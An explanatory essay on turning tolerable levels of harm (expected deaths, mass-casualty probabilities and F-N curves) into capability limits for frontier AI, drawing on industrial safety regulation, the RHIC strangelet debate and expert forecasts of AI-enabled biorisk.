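# Expected deaths, tail probabilities and F-N curves as limits on catastrophic AI risk

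## From a tolerable level of harm to a limit on AI capability

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as the largest models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three companies have published safety policies that contain capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a measured level of ability, for instance at finding security flaws in software or guiding the production of a pathogen, at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. Developers like these thresholds because they can test a model's abilities before it has harmed anyone. But the thresholds are based on ability rather than harm, so they don't specify how many deaths a company or a society is prepared to risk.

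Backward derivation turns a tolerable level of harm to society into a limit on AI capability. It uses a model of how the harm would occur to find the capability at which harm would exceed that level. The tolerable level can be expressed in three main ways: as expected deaths per year, as the yearly probability of an event that kills at least a stated number of people, or as a frequency-number (F-N) line, which sets a maximum frequency for every size of event. These can lead to different capability limits for the same AI model.

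### The steps

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed using a tolerable level of harm to set limits on AI capability. Companies had by then begun to write capability thresholds, but they had not set risk thresholds, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of the harm they would accept. In most industries, an operator decides whether to go ahead by comparing a risk estimate with the risk threshold. American nuclear regulators also use their safety goals indirectly, to decide which requirements to place on power plants, and the paper recommended this indirect use for AI.

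The first step is to choose a risk threshold, which must specify the harms, period and territory it covers as well as a number. A twelve-month period suits the business year but would miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop. The number also depends on which harms are counted together. American regulators of rocket launches once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic release and blast). When they merged the three, they set a single limit of 100 in a million, roughly the sum.

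The next step is a risk model, a chain of estimated quantities that leads from a capability to a probability and size of harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a very short chain. For each route to harm, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the harm that a success does. They then subtract the same product for a world without AI to get the added harm. The subtraction has to be in absolute terms because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, a 5% rise in deaths is a disaster for heart attacks but not for shark attacks.

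The analyst then looks for the capability at which the estimate crosses the risk threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people attempt a certain attack four times a year, that a successful attack kills 500, and that without AI one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. Expected deaths are then 4 × 0.001 × 500 = 2 a year. If the risk threshold allows one added expected death a year, the success rate can rise to at most 0.0015, which gives 4 × 0.0015 × 500 = 3 expected deaths a year. The capability threshold is the test score at which experts judge that a model's help would raise the success rate to 0.0015.

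Safeguards can raise the capability limit. If the developer can deny the model's help to nine attackers in ten, the tenth could succeed with probability 0.006 before the average across all ten reached 0.0015. A model above the original threshold might therefore be tolerable with those safeguards, which is why the method attaches a set of safeguards to each capability threshold.

The arithmetic is easy, but converting a test score into a success rate is difficult. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues could use incident records and simulated networks in which models attempt whole attacks. For biological attacks, they found almost nothing to calibrate against, because there have been effectively no successful sophisticated attacks in the modern era, and they declined to give a number.

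### Inform, but not determine

Koessler and colleagues proposed that companies use risk thresholds to inform their capability thresholds, but warned that risk thresholds should not determine them. They saw advantages in stating a limit on harm. It expresses the harm from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, so that a company does not accidentally tolerate far more of one than of the other. Setting the limit in advance also leaves a company less room to decide afterwards that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

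They distrusted the estimates. There have been few AI incidents, rare and very large events are hard to estimate in any industry, and a firm that must stay under a limit has a motive to estimate low. Knowledge is also split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know the attackers. So expert judgement and ordinary principles of safe design should count alongside the estimate. Even after an estimate shows too much risk, a company might leave a capability threshold unchanged if the capability brings large benefits or the company has good reason to doubt the estimate. This exemption is wide because such estimates are easy to doubt.

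In 2026 companies follow about half of this advice, in that they decide by capability. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model was the first to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. The threshold is roughly the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and it includes no probability or amount of harm. Two weeks earlier OpenAI had said that it was rewriting the policy behind the threshold, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is closer to a measure of harm because it refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", but it gives no figure for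 that harm.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy paired capability levels with the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic changed the policy substantially in February 2026. The main chapters of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, cover recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and periodic risk reports.

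The risk threshold itself is still missing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one company's policy had no explicit risk tolerance, only what its capability thresholds implied, and called for a maximum defined by probability and severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists how to tie criteria for acceptable risk to actual harms as an unsolved problem. It adds that developers measure added risk against different baselines: human performance, a competitor's model, or their own previous model. If the baseline rises with each release, total risk can grow greatly even though each increase looks small. In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* still described existing thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capability.

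Anterola and colleagues make the most direct recent attempt to derive a capability limit from a tolerable level of harm, but even they repeat the 2024 advice that harm should inform the limit and not determine it. They propose that enhanced safeguards begin once a model can complete an entire simulated attack on a corporate network at a rate distinguishable from zero. They chose this trigger because of the jump in ability, and they say they would keep it even if their harm figures changed. The 2024 advice still describes how companies decide, though largely because companies have published so few limits on harm from which a capability limit could be derived.

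### Risk to a person and risk to a society

Regulators in older industries separate two kinds of risk to life. Individual risk is the probability that a particular person dies from an activity in a year. If everyone exposed faces the same individual risk, multiplying it by the number of people exposed gives the expected deaths per year. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology's glossary *risk metrics* lists this quantity as "potential loss of life". Societal risk concerns the effect on the population as a whole.

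*Safety Standards*, a chapter in an engineering textbook from the Dutch university TU Delft, gives the example of a car that has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a death through technical failure. A thousand such cars would cause one death per century on average, while 10 million would cause 100 deaths a year. That many deaths may well cause public anger, although each driver's own risk is the same in both cases.

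For AI the gap can be far wider. Suppose an AI system adds a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 of a pandemic that kills 8 million people, about one in a thousand of everyone alive. Each person's added risk of death is one in a million per year. Many regulators use that figure as their limit for individual risk, according to Koessler and colleagues. Yet the expected deaths are 8,000 a year. A limit on individual risk would allow this system, so a derivation for catastrophic harm has to start from societal risk.

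The term "societal risk" is used in more than one way, however. In the car example it means total deaths, regardless of how many people die in each crash. Regulators more often mean the risk that many people die in a single event. A hundred crashes that kill one person each cause as many deaths as one accident that kills a hundred, and much of the argument over risk measures is about whether a measure should treat the two cases differently.

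"Tolerable" also has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech. A risk is acceptable when nobody need do more about it. It is tolerable when people put up with it for a benefit, provided the operator keeps reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. British regulators call this duty ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". They reject risks above the tolerable region however much it would cost to reduce them. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A capability limit derived from a tolerable level of harm starts from the upper boundary, so it marks the point where a model becomes intolerable, and a model just below it may still be some way from safe.

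### Three measures of the same accidents

The following table describes an invented activity that can cause three kinds of accident.

| Deaths in the accident (N) | Frequency per year | Expected deaths per year | F(N): accidents per year with N or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 (once in 10 years) | 0.1 | 0.1101 |
| 10 | 0.01 (once in 100 years) | 0.1 | 0.0101 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 (once in 10,000 years) | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

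Expected deaths are the deaths in each outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. Here each kind of accident contributes 0.1 expected deaths a year, for a total of 0.3 a year, or three a decade. Someone who watched the activity for ten years would probably count fewer than three deaths, because two thirds of the average comes from accidents that rarely happen. When rare and very large events account for much or most of the average, the distribution of harm has a fat tail. Pandemics are a leading example.

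Tail probability is the yearly probability of an event that kills at least a stated number of people. If the stated number is 100, only the last row of the table counts, and the tail probability is 1 in 10,000. (For events this rare, frequency per year and probability per year are practically the same number.)

The F-N curve plots the last column. The number of deaths N is on the horizontal axis, and the frequency F of events with N or more deaths is on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step is a factor of ten. For the invented activity, the curve is a staircase. It starts at 0.1101 at N = 1, drops immediately to 0.0101, stays there through N = 10, drops to 0.0001, stays there through N = 1,000, and then drops off the bottom of the plot. The height of the curve at any N is the tail probability for that number of deaths.

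Expected deaths are in the curve too. An accident that kills ten people adds its frequency to F(1), to F(2), and so on up to F(10), which makes ten times in all, once for each death. Adding up F(N) over every N from 1 upward therefore gives the expected deaths:

E = F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + …

In the table, F(1) is 0.1101, the next nine values are 0.0101 each, and the 990 values from N = 11 to N = 1,000 are 0.0001 each. The sum is 0.1101 + 0.0909 + 0.099 = 0.3, as before. TU Delft's *Risk Curve* gives the geometric equivalent, that expected deaths equal the area under the F-N curve, which is true only on linear axes. On the logarithmic plot, the long, low step on the right looks negligible, though it accounts for about a third of the total.

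So expected deaths and the tail probability can both be calculated from the curve, but neither is enough to reconstruct it. If the table were replaced with one kind of accident that kills 1,000 people with a frequency of 0.0003 a year, expected deaths would stay at 0.3 a year, but the probability of an event with 100 or more deaths would triple. If instead the largest accident in the table killed a million people rather than a thousand, the probability of 100 or more deaths would stay at 1 in 10,000, but expected deaths would rise from 0.3 to 100.2 a year.

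### Drawing a limit on the curve

A regulator who wants to use the whole curve draws an F-N line and requires the curve to stay under it at every N. The usual form is

F(N) ≤ C/N^k

where C is the highest tolerable frequency of events with one or more deaths, and k is the slope of the line on the logarithmic plot. With k = 1, an event ten times larger must be ten times rarer. With k = 2 it must be a hundred times rarer. TU Delft calls the k = 1 line risk-neutral and the k = 2 line risk-averse.

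Whether the invented activity passes depends heavily on k. With C at 0.12 and k = 1, the line allows frequencies of 0.12, 0.012 and 0.00012 at one, ten and a thousand deaths, and the activity passes at all three. With k = 2, it still passes at one death, but the limit falls to 0.0012 at ten deaths and 0.00000012 at a thousand. The activity's frequencies are about eight times the limit at ten deaths and more than 800 times the limit at a thousand. Even the risk-neutral line (k = 1) differs from a limit on expected deaths, because it applies to each size separately and not to the total across sizes. The activity passes it with expected deaths of 0.3, although C is only 0.12.

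Existing rules give little help with the choice. The British rule fixes a single point, while the Dutch line for industrial sites has k = 2. A survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found that limits for accidents with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year.

The capability limit depends on which measure of risk is used. In the earlier example, a successful attack killed 500 people, and the limit on expected deaths let the success rate rise by 0.0005. If the attack would kill 1,000 people, the permitted rise halves under this limit. The permitted rise stays the same under a limit on the probability of 100 or more deaths, and falls to a quarter under an F-N line with k = 2.

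The same problem arises in estimates for actual models. Anterola and colleagues calculate, from inputs they call illustrative, that public access to a model as able as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in expected harm from cyberattacks. About 73% of that comes from phishing, fraudulent business email and common malware, in many incidents, each far too small to count as catastrophic under California's frontier AI law, SB-53, which requires a single incident to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A limit on expected harm could rule out such a release because of these small incidents alone, even though they would not count towards a limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

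The positions differ on whether such a limit should give more weight to a thousand deaths in one event than to a thousand deaths that occur one at a time, and if so, how much more.

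## The case for limiting expected deaths

A limit on expected deaths gives every death the same weight, whether the person dies alone or with a thousand others. Giving extra weight to deaths in disasters can leave everyone at greater risk. Suppose that a country of a million people can afford only one of two safeguards. The first would prevent an average of twelve deaths a year in separate accidents. The second would remove a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a disaster that kills 10,000 people, which comes to ten expected deaths a year. If everyone is equally exposed, the first safeguard lowers each person's yearly risk of death by 12 in a million, and the second lowers it by only 10 in a million. A government that gives extra weight to disasters may still choose the second, which would leave every citizen more likely to die than if it had chosen the first.

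Analysts can also add expected deaths across hazards. If an AI model's help to hackers adds three expected deaths a year and its help to biological attackers adds five, the total is eight. This holds even if the two kinds of attack tend to happen together, for example because a war makes both more likely. Analysts can also add the probabilities of two kinds of rare mass-casualty event to get an approximate total, but that total leaves out every event too small to count as mass-casualty.

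If a government measures all risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, it can spend its safety budget where it saves the most lives. Tengs et al. (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, collected cost estimates for 587 measures. Some saved more money than they cost, and others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical measures and $2.8 million for toxin control. At those medians, the money that saves one year of life through toxin control would save about 147 years through medicine.

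John Graham, who worked on the data with Tengs, said that misdirected federal regulation amounted to the "statistical murder" of 60,000 Americans a year. Heinzerling, in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions*, replied that the data do not show this, and that the research rests on controversial moral judgements about whose life is worth saving. One such judgement is whether to count all deaths equally or to count life-years, which gives a child's death far more weight than a pensioner's.

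### Putting a price on expected deaths

At a plant where 200 workers each face a yearly risk of death of 1 in 20,000, the potential loss of life is 200 × 0.00005 = 0.01 deaths a year, or one death a century on average. Dividing expected deaths by the hours of exposure allows comparison between jobs with different hours. The Norwegian university NTNU defines the fatal accident rate as expected deaths per 100 million hours, roughly the working lives of 1,000 people. If each worker at the plant works 2,000 hours a year, the plant's rate is 2.5.

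Engineers also use expected deaths to find where a risk comes from. Gexcon's *Societal Risk* (2024), a guide to software for chemical sites, describes maps that colour an area red if it contributes a large share of the expected deaths. A red area may still comply with the site's F-N line, because the colour shows only the area's share of the total.

A value of statistical life converts expected deaths into a sum of money. British officials call it the value of preventing a fatality, and Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013), in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*, explain how to derive it. If a road improvement cuts the risk of death in the coming year by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, it prevents one death on average. If each of them would pay £20 for the improvement, the value of preventing a fatality is the total they would pay, £2 million.

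The philosopher Jonathan Wolff notes that many people find this way of deciding "astonishingly cold and heartless", because it seems to put a price on life. Its defenders answer that the £2 million is what a large group would pay for a small reduction in everyone's risk, not the price of any particular person's life. HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005) therefore tells British officials not to use its methods for decisions about a specific, known individual.

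A more practical worry is that people answer the survey questions inconsistently. In a 1982 British survey, over a third of respondents, not counting those who would pay nothing, offered the same amount for two risk reductions of different sizes. A government reviewer put the middle of the survey's results at about £890,000 but recommended £500,000, mainly because a higher figure would have upset the balance between saving lives and saving travel time. The transport department adopted £500,000 in 1988.

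Today's figure is higher. In *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About three quarters of this is for the loss of life itself and the rest is financial.

Suppose a new valve would halve expected deaths at the plant, from 0.01 to 0.005 a year. The benefit is 0.005 × £2,264,000, or about £11,300 a year. British railway companies do the same multiplication, according to *Risk management*, a guide from RSSB, the industry's safety board. Under the ALARP duty, the operator must pay more than the benefit if necessary, until the cost is grossly disproportionate to it. HSE has no formula for gross disproportion, but its nuclear inspectors start from a ratio of cost to benefit of up to 3 for workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.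 With a ratio of 3, the operator should fit the valve if it costs up to about £34,000 a year.

*CBA to demonstrate ALARP* (Goodfellow, 2025) describes how pipeline operators make the comparison the other way round. They divide the cost of a measure by the number of deaths it prevents and compare the result with the official value. If the valve costs £60,000 a year, that is £12 million per death prevented, more than five times the official value, so the operator could probably refuse to install it.

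British practice has moved towards giving all deaths the same value. *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007) found that people clearly dreaded murder, train accidents, fires in public places and drowning more than other causes of death. One of the report's three studies still recommended a uniform value, because the low risk of dying in these ways offset the dread. The railways had already stopped giving a higher value to deaths in large accidents in 2003. According to Jongejan's *How safe is safe enough?* (2008), Dutch analysts of flood defences also count each death equally, although Dutch rules for industrial sites give extra weight to large accidents.

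All this supports a common price per death more directly than a common cap on deaths. If one company can prevent an expected death for £100,000 and another only for £50 million, a cap that holds both to the same level makes the second company spend a lot to save few lives. Jongejan therefore concludes that limits on societal risk should differ between activities where the cost of reducing risk differs greatly. A fixed cap on the expected deaths from an AI model needs a further argument, such as the British view that some risks are intolerable however much it costs to reduce them.

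### The collider at Brookhaven

The physicist Adrian Kent used expected deaths to judge a catastrophe far larger than any that industrial regulators plan for. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to run the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. A reader asked Scientific American whether the collider could create miniature black holes that would swallow the planet. The physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed that idea in the magazine, but suggested that the collisions might produce strangelets, small lumps of a hypothetical form of matter. Newspapers reported this, and Brookhaven's director asked a team of physicists to review the danger.

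In the worst case, a negatively charged strangelet would fuse with ordinary nuclei, grow, and eventually consume the Earth. The physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this could not happen, and they also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays cause similar collisions. The Brookhaven team argued from the survival of the Moon, which cosmic rays have struck for 4.5 billion years. A group at CERN, the European physics laboratory, argued from the observed rate of exploding stars and concluded that the probability of RHIC quickly destroying the Earth during its ten-year life was below 2×10^-8, or 1 in 50 million. The group called this "a safe and stringent upper bound".

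Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the bound by the six billion people then alive:

2×10^-8 × 6×10^9 = 120 expected deaths

The Brookhaven team's bounds ranged from 2×10^-11 to 10^-5, depending on how cautious its assumptions were, and the weakest allowed 60,000 expected deaths. These bounds are the highest risks consistent with the evidence from nature, not forecasts, and Kent accepted that the risk was zero if current theory was right. But physicists and commentators had said that the bounds were reassuring enough without the theory. Kent replied that anyone who relies on a bound alone must be willing to go ahead if the risk is exactly that high.

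Kent thought it clear that the American government would not have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people, and he guessed that most people would put the acceptable number below about ten. He used two principles from risk analysis to compare 120 certain deaths with a small chance of six billion. The first is that a gamble is at least as bad as its average result, and the second is that N deaths are at least N times as bad for society as one. Together they imply that a gamble with an average of 120 deaths is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths.

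Kent also assumes aversion to large losses, so he treats expected deaths as a lower bound on how serious a risk is. His test does not need that assumption, because someone who gives every death equal weight will consider the two cases equally bad and will also reject a risk at the CERN bound. The same test applies to the AI system in the earlier example, which added a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 8 million people. A government that would not license a model certain to kill 8,000 people a year should not license that system either. Under a limit of one expected death a year, the added yearly probability of that pandemic could be at most 1 in 8 million.

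Kent called a risk negligible only if expected deaths were well below one, since even one certain death would not be negligible. With six billion people alive, the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone must then be well below 1.6×10^-10. The CERN bound is more than a hundred times too high. Even the Brookhaven team's most favourable bound is equivalent, in expected deaths, to a 1 in 8 chance of killing one person.

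Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN group, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. A probability of 2×10^-8 sounds negligible and is close to an American's yearly risk of being killed by a shark. Kent answered that every risk analysis must consider the size of a loss as well as its probability. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a dollar is better than the same chance of losing a million dollars. The shark comparison leaves out the size of the loss, because a shark attack kills one person and the strangelet would kill everyone.

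The physicists' statements support Kent's complaint that nobody had thought carefully about what risk was acceptable. In the first version of its review, the Brookhaven team wrote that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The CERN group wrote that its bound made RHIC safe to run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and at a risk of 2×10^-8 per run, the Earth would more likely than not be destroyed in that time. After Kent's criticisms, the Brookhaven team removed its reassuring phrases and said it was not trying to decide what bound was acceptable. Kent (2000) reports in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that the team also conceded that strangelets with particularly unfortunate properties could invalidate all the bounds from nature.

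Kent's test is weakest in its use of the word "certain". People may refuse to approve an experiment that is certain to kill 120 people because they think it wrong to knowingly kill any number of people for the sake of physics. Yet governments approve motorways knowing that some people will almost certainly die on them. If the refusal comes from a rule against knowing killing, it is little guide to a risk that will almost certainly kill nobody. Kent could reply that the motorway's benefits justify the deaths and that few people would think the same of RHIC. The acceptable number of deaths would then depend on the benefits, which are much harder to agree on for AI than for a physics experiment.

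### How small is small enough?

Kent also compared the collider with British policy on radioactive waste. The National Radiological Protection Board required operators of waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people until it was below 10^-6 per year. Kent assumed that a typical accident would kill about five people, which gives 5×10^-6 expected deaths a year. A catastrophe that killed six billion people would need a yearly probability of about 10^-15 to give the same number of expected deaths. The CERN bound works out to 2×10^-9 per year, about two million times higher.

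This comparison is less secure than the figure of 120 deaths. The British figure limits the risk to each person in the most exposed group, which could include anywhere from a few people to a few hundred. If the group has 300 people instead of five, the equivalent limit for a global catastrophe rises to about 5×10^-14. If the rule is purely a limit on individual risk, it would allow a 10^-6 yearly chance of killing everyone, which is a billion times looser than Kent's limit. The British policy supports 10^-15 only if it was meant to limit total deaths.

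Counting future lives makes the limit much stricter. Kent supposed that about 10^10 people could live on the Earth at any time for another 10^9 years, each for 100 years. That gives 10^10 × 10^9 / 10^2 = 10^17 lives, ten million times the present population. If each counts as much as a life today, the limit falls from 10^-15 to 10^-22 per year. Kent saw no good reason to prefer a stranger alive today to a stranger born later, and the radiation board likewise required at least equal protection for people living at any time in the future. He acknowledged that it is hard to say who bears the loss when people are never born. He suggested that readers ask whether the death of everyone would be far worse than the death of almost everyone. Readers who think it would not be have little reason to accept the extra factor of ten million.

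The factor also depends on discounting, which gives less weight to later benefits. HSE uses an effective rate of 1.5% a year for safety benefits. At a constant 1.5%, the whole future counts for about 67 years of the present population's life, which is less than one lifespan, and Kent's ten-million-fold tightening disappears. HSE lowers the rate for benefits more than 30 years away, which would restore some of the distant future's weight. Even so, the rules of two British public bodies could lead to very different limits on the same catastrophe.

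It is doubtful that anyone can show a risk to be as low as 10^-15. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose that a safety argument has a 1 in a million chance of a serious flaw, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in a million. The possibility of a flaw alone then contributes 10^-12 to the risk, a thousand times Kent's limit. Few scientific arguments are that unlikely to be seriously flawed, and no argument about the effects of AI comes close.

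Kent thought it premature to complain that such strict limits would stop many human activities besides collider experiments, because more theory and cautious preliminary experiments could almost certainly have lowered the risk bounds for RHIC. He was ready to reconsider if a consistent policy proved impossible. He also granted that the benefits of an experiment, including the small chance of a discovery that saves many lives, might justify a risk, but said this would not make the risk negligible.

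Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven preferred to compare the collider with natural dangers. An asteroid big enough to threaten human extinction hits the Earth with a probability of roughly 10^-9 to 10^-8 per year, so on this view an artificial risk below about 10^-9 per year is acceptable. That would still allow six expected deaths a year. Kent answered that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not justify those deaths by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

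### A steady toll and a rare disaster

The main objection to expected deaths is that a single number doesn't show how the deaths occur. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, rejected defining risk as probability times consequence because that equates a rare disaster with frequent small harms, which are "clearly not the same thing at all". They wrote that conveying a risk takes "a whole curve" rather than a single number. They added that even one curve is not enough, because analysts are uncertain about the curve itself and need a family of curves.

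An industry that kills six people every year has the same expected deaths as one with a yearly chance of 1 in a billion of killing six billion. In the first industry, a regulator can count the deaths, see whether they exceed the limit and order changes. In the second, there will almost certainly be no deaths to count, and there would probably be none for decades even if the true yearly chance were 1 in 1,000. The regulator has to trust a model, and may not find out that it is wrong until the catastrophe happens.

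Defenders of expected deaths can accept all of this. Kaplan and Garrick were defining risk, and a good definition keeps as much information as possible. A limit has to reduce that information to yes or no, and even under an F-N line, many different curves get the same result. A company can publish the whole curve and still base its decision on expected deaths. If a disaster would cause more deaths later, through famine or the collapse of hospitals, the analyst should add them to the count, as Kent did with future lives. Defenders object only to giving deaths extra weight just because they happen together.

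That reply doesn't cover harms that can't be expressed as deaths. Jongejan notes that the cost-benefit analyses for Dutch flood defences use average losses, which implicitly assumes that people can insure themselves fully at a fair price. When they can't, bearing a risk typically costs more than the average loss. A flooded province can draw on the rest of the country, but after a global pandemic there may be no unaffected region rich enough to pay. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argued in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984) that no formula based on the number of deaths is adequate, partly because an accident can signal future trouble. If an AI system helped to cause an outbreak that killed three people, a government might still have good reason to withdraw every similar model.

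Defenders of a limit on expected deaths also need to be able to estimate the average. Accident records from similar plants can provide an estimate for the plant with 200 workers. But for a fat-tailed harm such as a pandemic, a small change in the assumed probability of the largest outcomes can greatly change the capability limit.

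## The case for limiting the probability of a mass-casualty event

A limit on tail probability does not depend on that average. It has the form

P(deaths ≥ N*) ≤ p*

where N* is a number of deaths and p* is the highest tolerable yearly probability of an event that kills at least that many people. For an AI model, the probability to compare with p* is the added probability, the rise over a world without the model. A government might decide, for example, that AI may add at most a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people or more. (That limit is invented, and the examples below reuse it.) British regulators have a rule of this form for industrial accidents, with N* at 50 and p* at 1 in 5,000.

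Suppose two analysts agree that a model adds a yearly probability of 1 in 2,000 of an epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths, but disagree about how bad the epidemic would be. One expects 500,000 deaths on average and the other expects 50 million, so they estimate 250 and 25,000 added expected deaths a year. A limit on expected deaths could allow the model on the first estimate and forbid it on the second. Both analysts would allow it under the probability limit of 1 in 1,000 a year, without having to settle their disagreement first.

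They still need to estimate how likely an outbreak is to reach N*. This is fairly easy if most outbreaks would kill either a few dozen people or several million. If a typical outbreak would kill about 100,000, a small error in estimating how fast the disease spreads could move most of the probability from one side of N* to the other. The measure therefore works best when few plausible outcomes lie close to N*.

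A tail probability also describes the event that people want to prevent. A voter who hears of a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people understands the event and can form an opinion on whether the chance is too high. N* can mark a point at which the harm changes in kind, such as the number of patients that would fill every hospital in a region. The measure also keeps a rule meant for catastrophes from counting everyday crime, such as the phishing and fraud that dominate the cyber estimate by Anterola and colleagues.

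### Asking experts for the probability

Because the event is specific, researchers can ask experts how likely it is. The leading example for AI is a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from specialists and from people with a record of accurate forecasts. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The respondents estimated its probability for 2028, then estimated it again under thirteen assumptions about what large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, could do.

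The median expert put the baseline at 0.3%, or about 1 in 330. The median rose to 1.5%, or about 1 in 67, on the assumption that an LLM would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests troubleshooting of laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that some other capabilities raised the experts' forecasts by about as much.

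The difference between the two medians is 1.2 percentage points, twelve times the invented limit of 1 in 1,000. This is only a rough guide to the added probability, because the difference between two medians may not equal the median of the experts' individual differences. The question covers every human-caused epidemic, whether or not AI played a part, so forecasters don't have to decide which epidemics AI caused, which might be unclear even after the event.

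In the same study, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. The forecast fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaking (tricks that make a model ignore its safety rules) and the law required makers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. These safeguards reduce the added probability from 0.95 percentage points to 0.1, which is exactly the invented limit, so they would make an otherwise intolerable capability just tolerable. But only governments can require screening, so an AI developer that relied on this forecast would be relying on laws in several countries.

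Setting a limit on AI capability requires an estimate of the capability's own effect, which conditional forecasts may overstate. The experts imagined an LLM that passed the virology test in early 2026. If that happened, AI would probably be advancing quickly in other ways too, and some experts may have raised their forecasts for that reason.

The estimates behind the medians also vary widely. In a later survey by the institute, 77 respondents gave a median of 0.3% for a similar event, but a quarter answered 0.005% or less and another quarter answered 1% or more, so the upper quartile was 200 times the lower. If the lower figure is right, AI could make such an outbreak twenty times as likely without breaking the limit of 1 in 1,000. AI would reach the same limit by raising the risk by only a tenth if the 1% figure is right.

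### Scoring the forecasters

Researchers can later check a forecast of this kind, since by the end of 2028 an epidemic will either have killed more than 100,000 people or not. They can't check an estimate of expected deaths this way, because the average can't be determined from the deaths in a single year.

Forecasts of rare events, however, take a long time to check. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is about 97% if the true yearly probability is 0.3%, and still about 86% if it is 1.5%. A decade with no epidemic would therefore do little to show which forecast was better, even though one is five times the other. Researchers have to score the forecasters on related questions that can be answered sooner, and hope that skill on those carries over to rare events.

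On one such question in the 2025 study, most of the experts thought that no LLM would match the top virologists on the test until after 2030. Williams and colleagues then found that LLMs had already done so, including OpenAI's o3 as of April 2025.

In the later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues provided a second check by asking 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result of a randomised trial. The trial, run by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use LLMs from summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The three most important tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and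 producing a virus that laboratories commonly use.

| Share of novices who complete all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups' results was not statistically significant. The median respondent had expected LLMs to more than double the success rate. Superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least, although these groups of forecasters were small. If that pattern holds, a government setting a limit on tail probability should not rely on specialists alone for its estimates.

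LLMs improved at a written virology test much faster than the experts expected, but helped novices in the laboratory less than they expected. Someone who used the 1.5% forecast to set a capability threshold by backward derivation would have placed it at the test score that o3 reached in April 2025. Yet when Parry and colleagues asked for the risk in 2028, after LLMs had reached that score, the median was still 0.3%. The respondents were different, but the later question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The 1.5% figure is therefore a doubtful estimate of today's risk. The trial doesn't show that the risk is low either, because it tested novices with models far weaker than today's.

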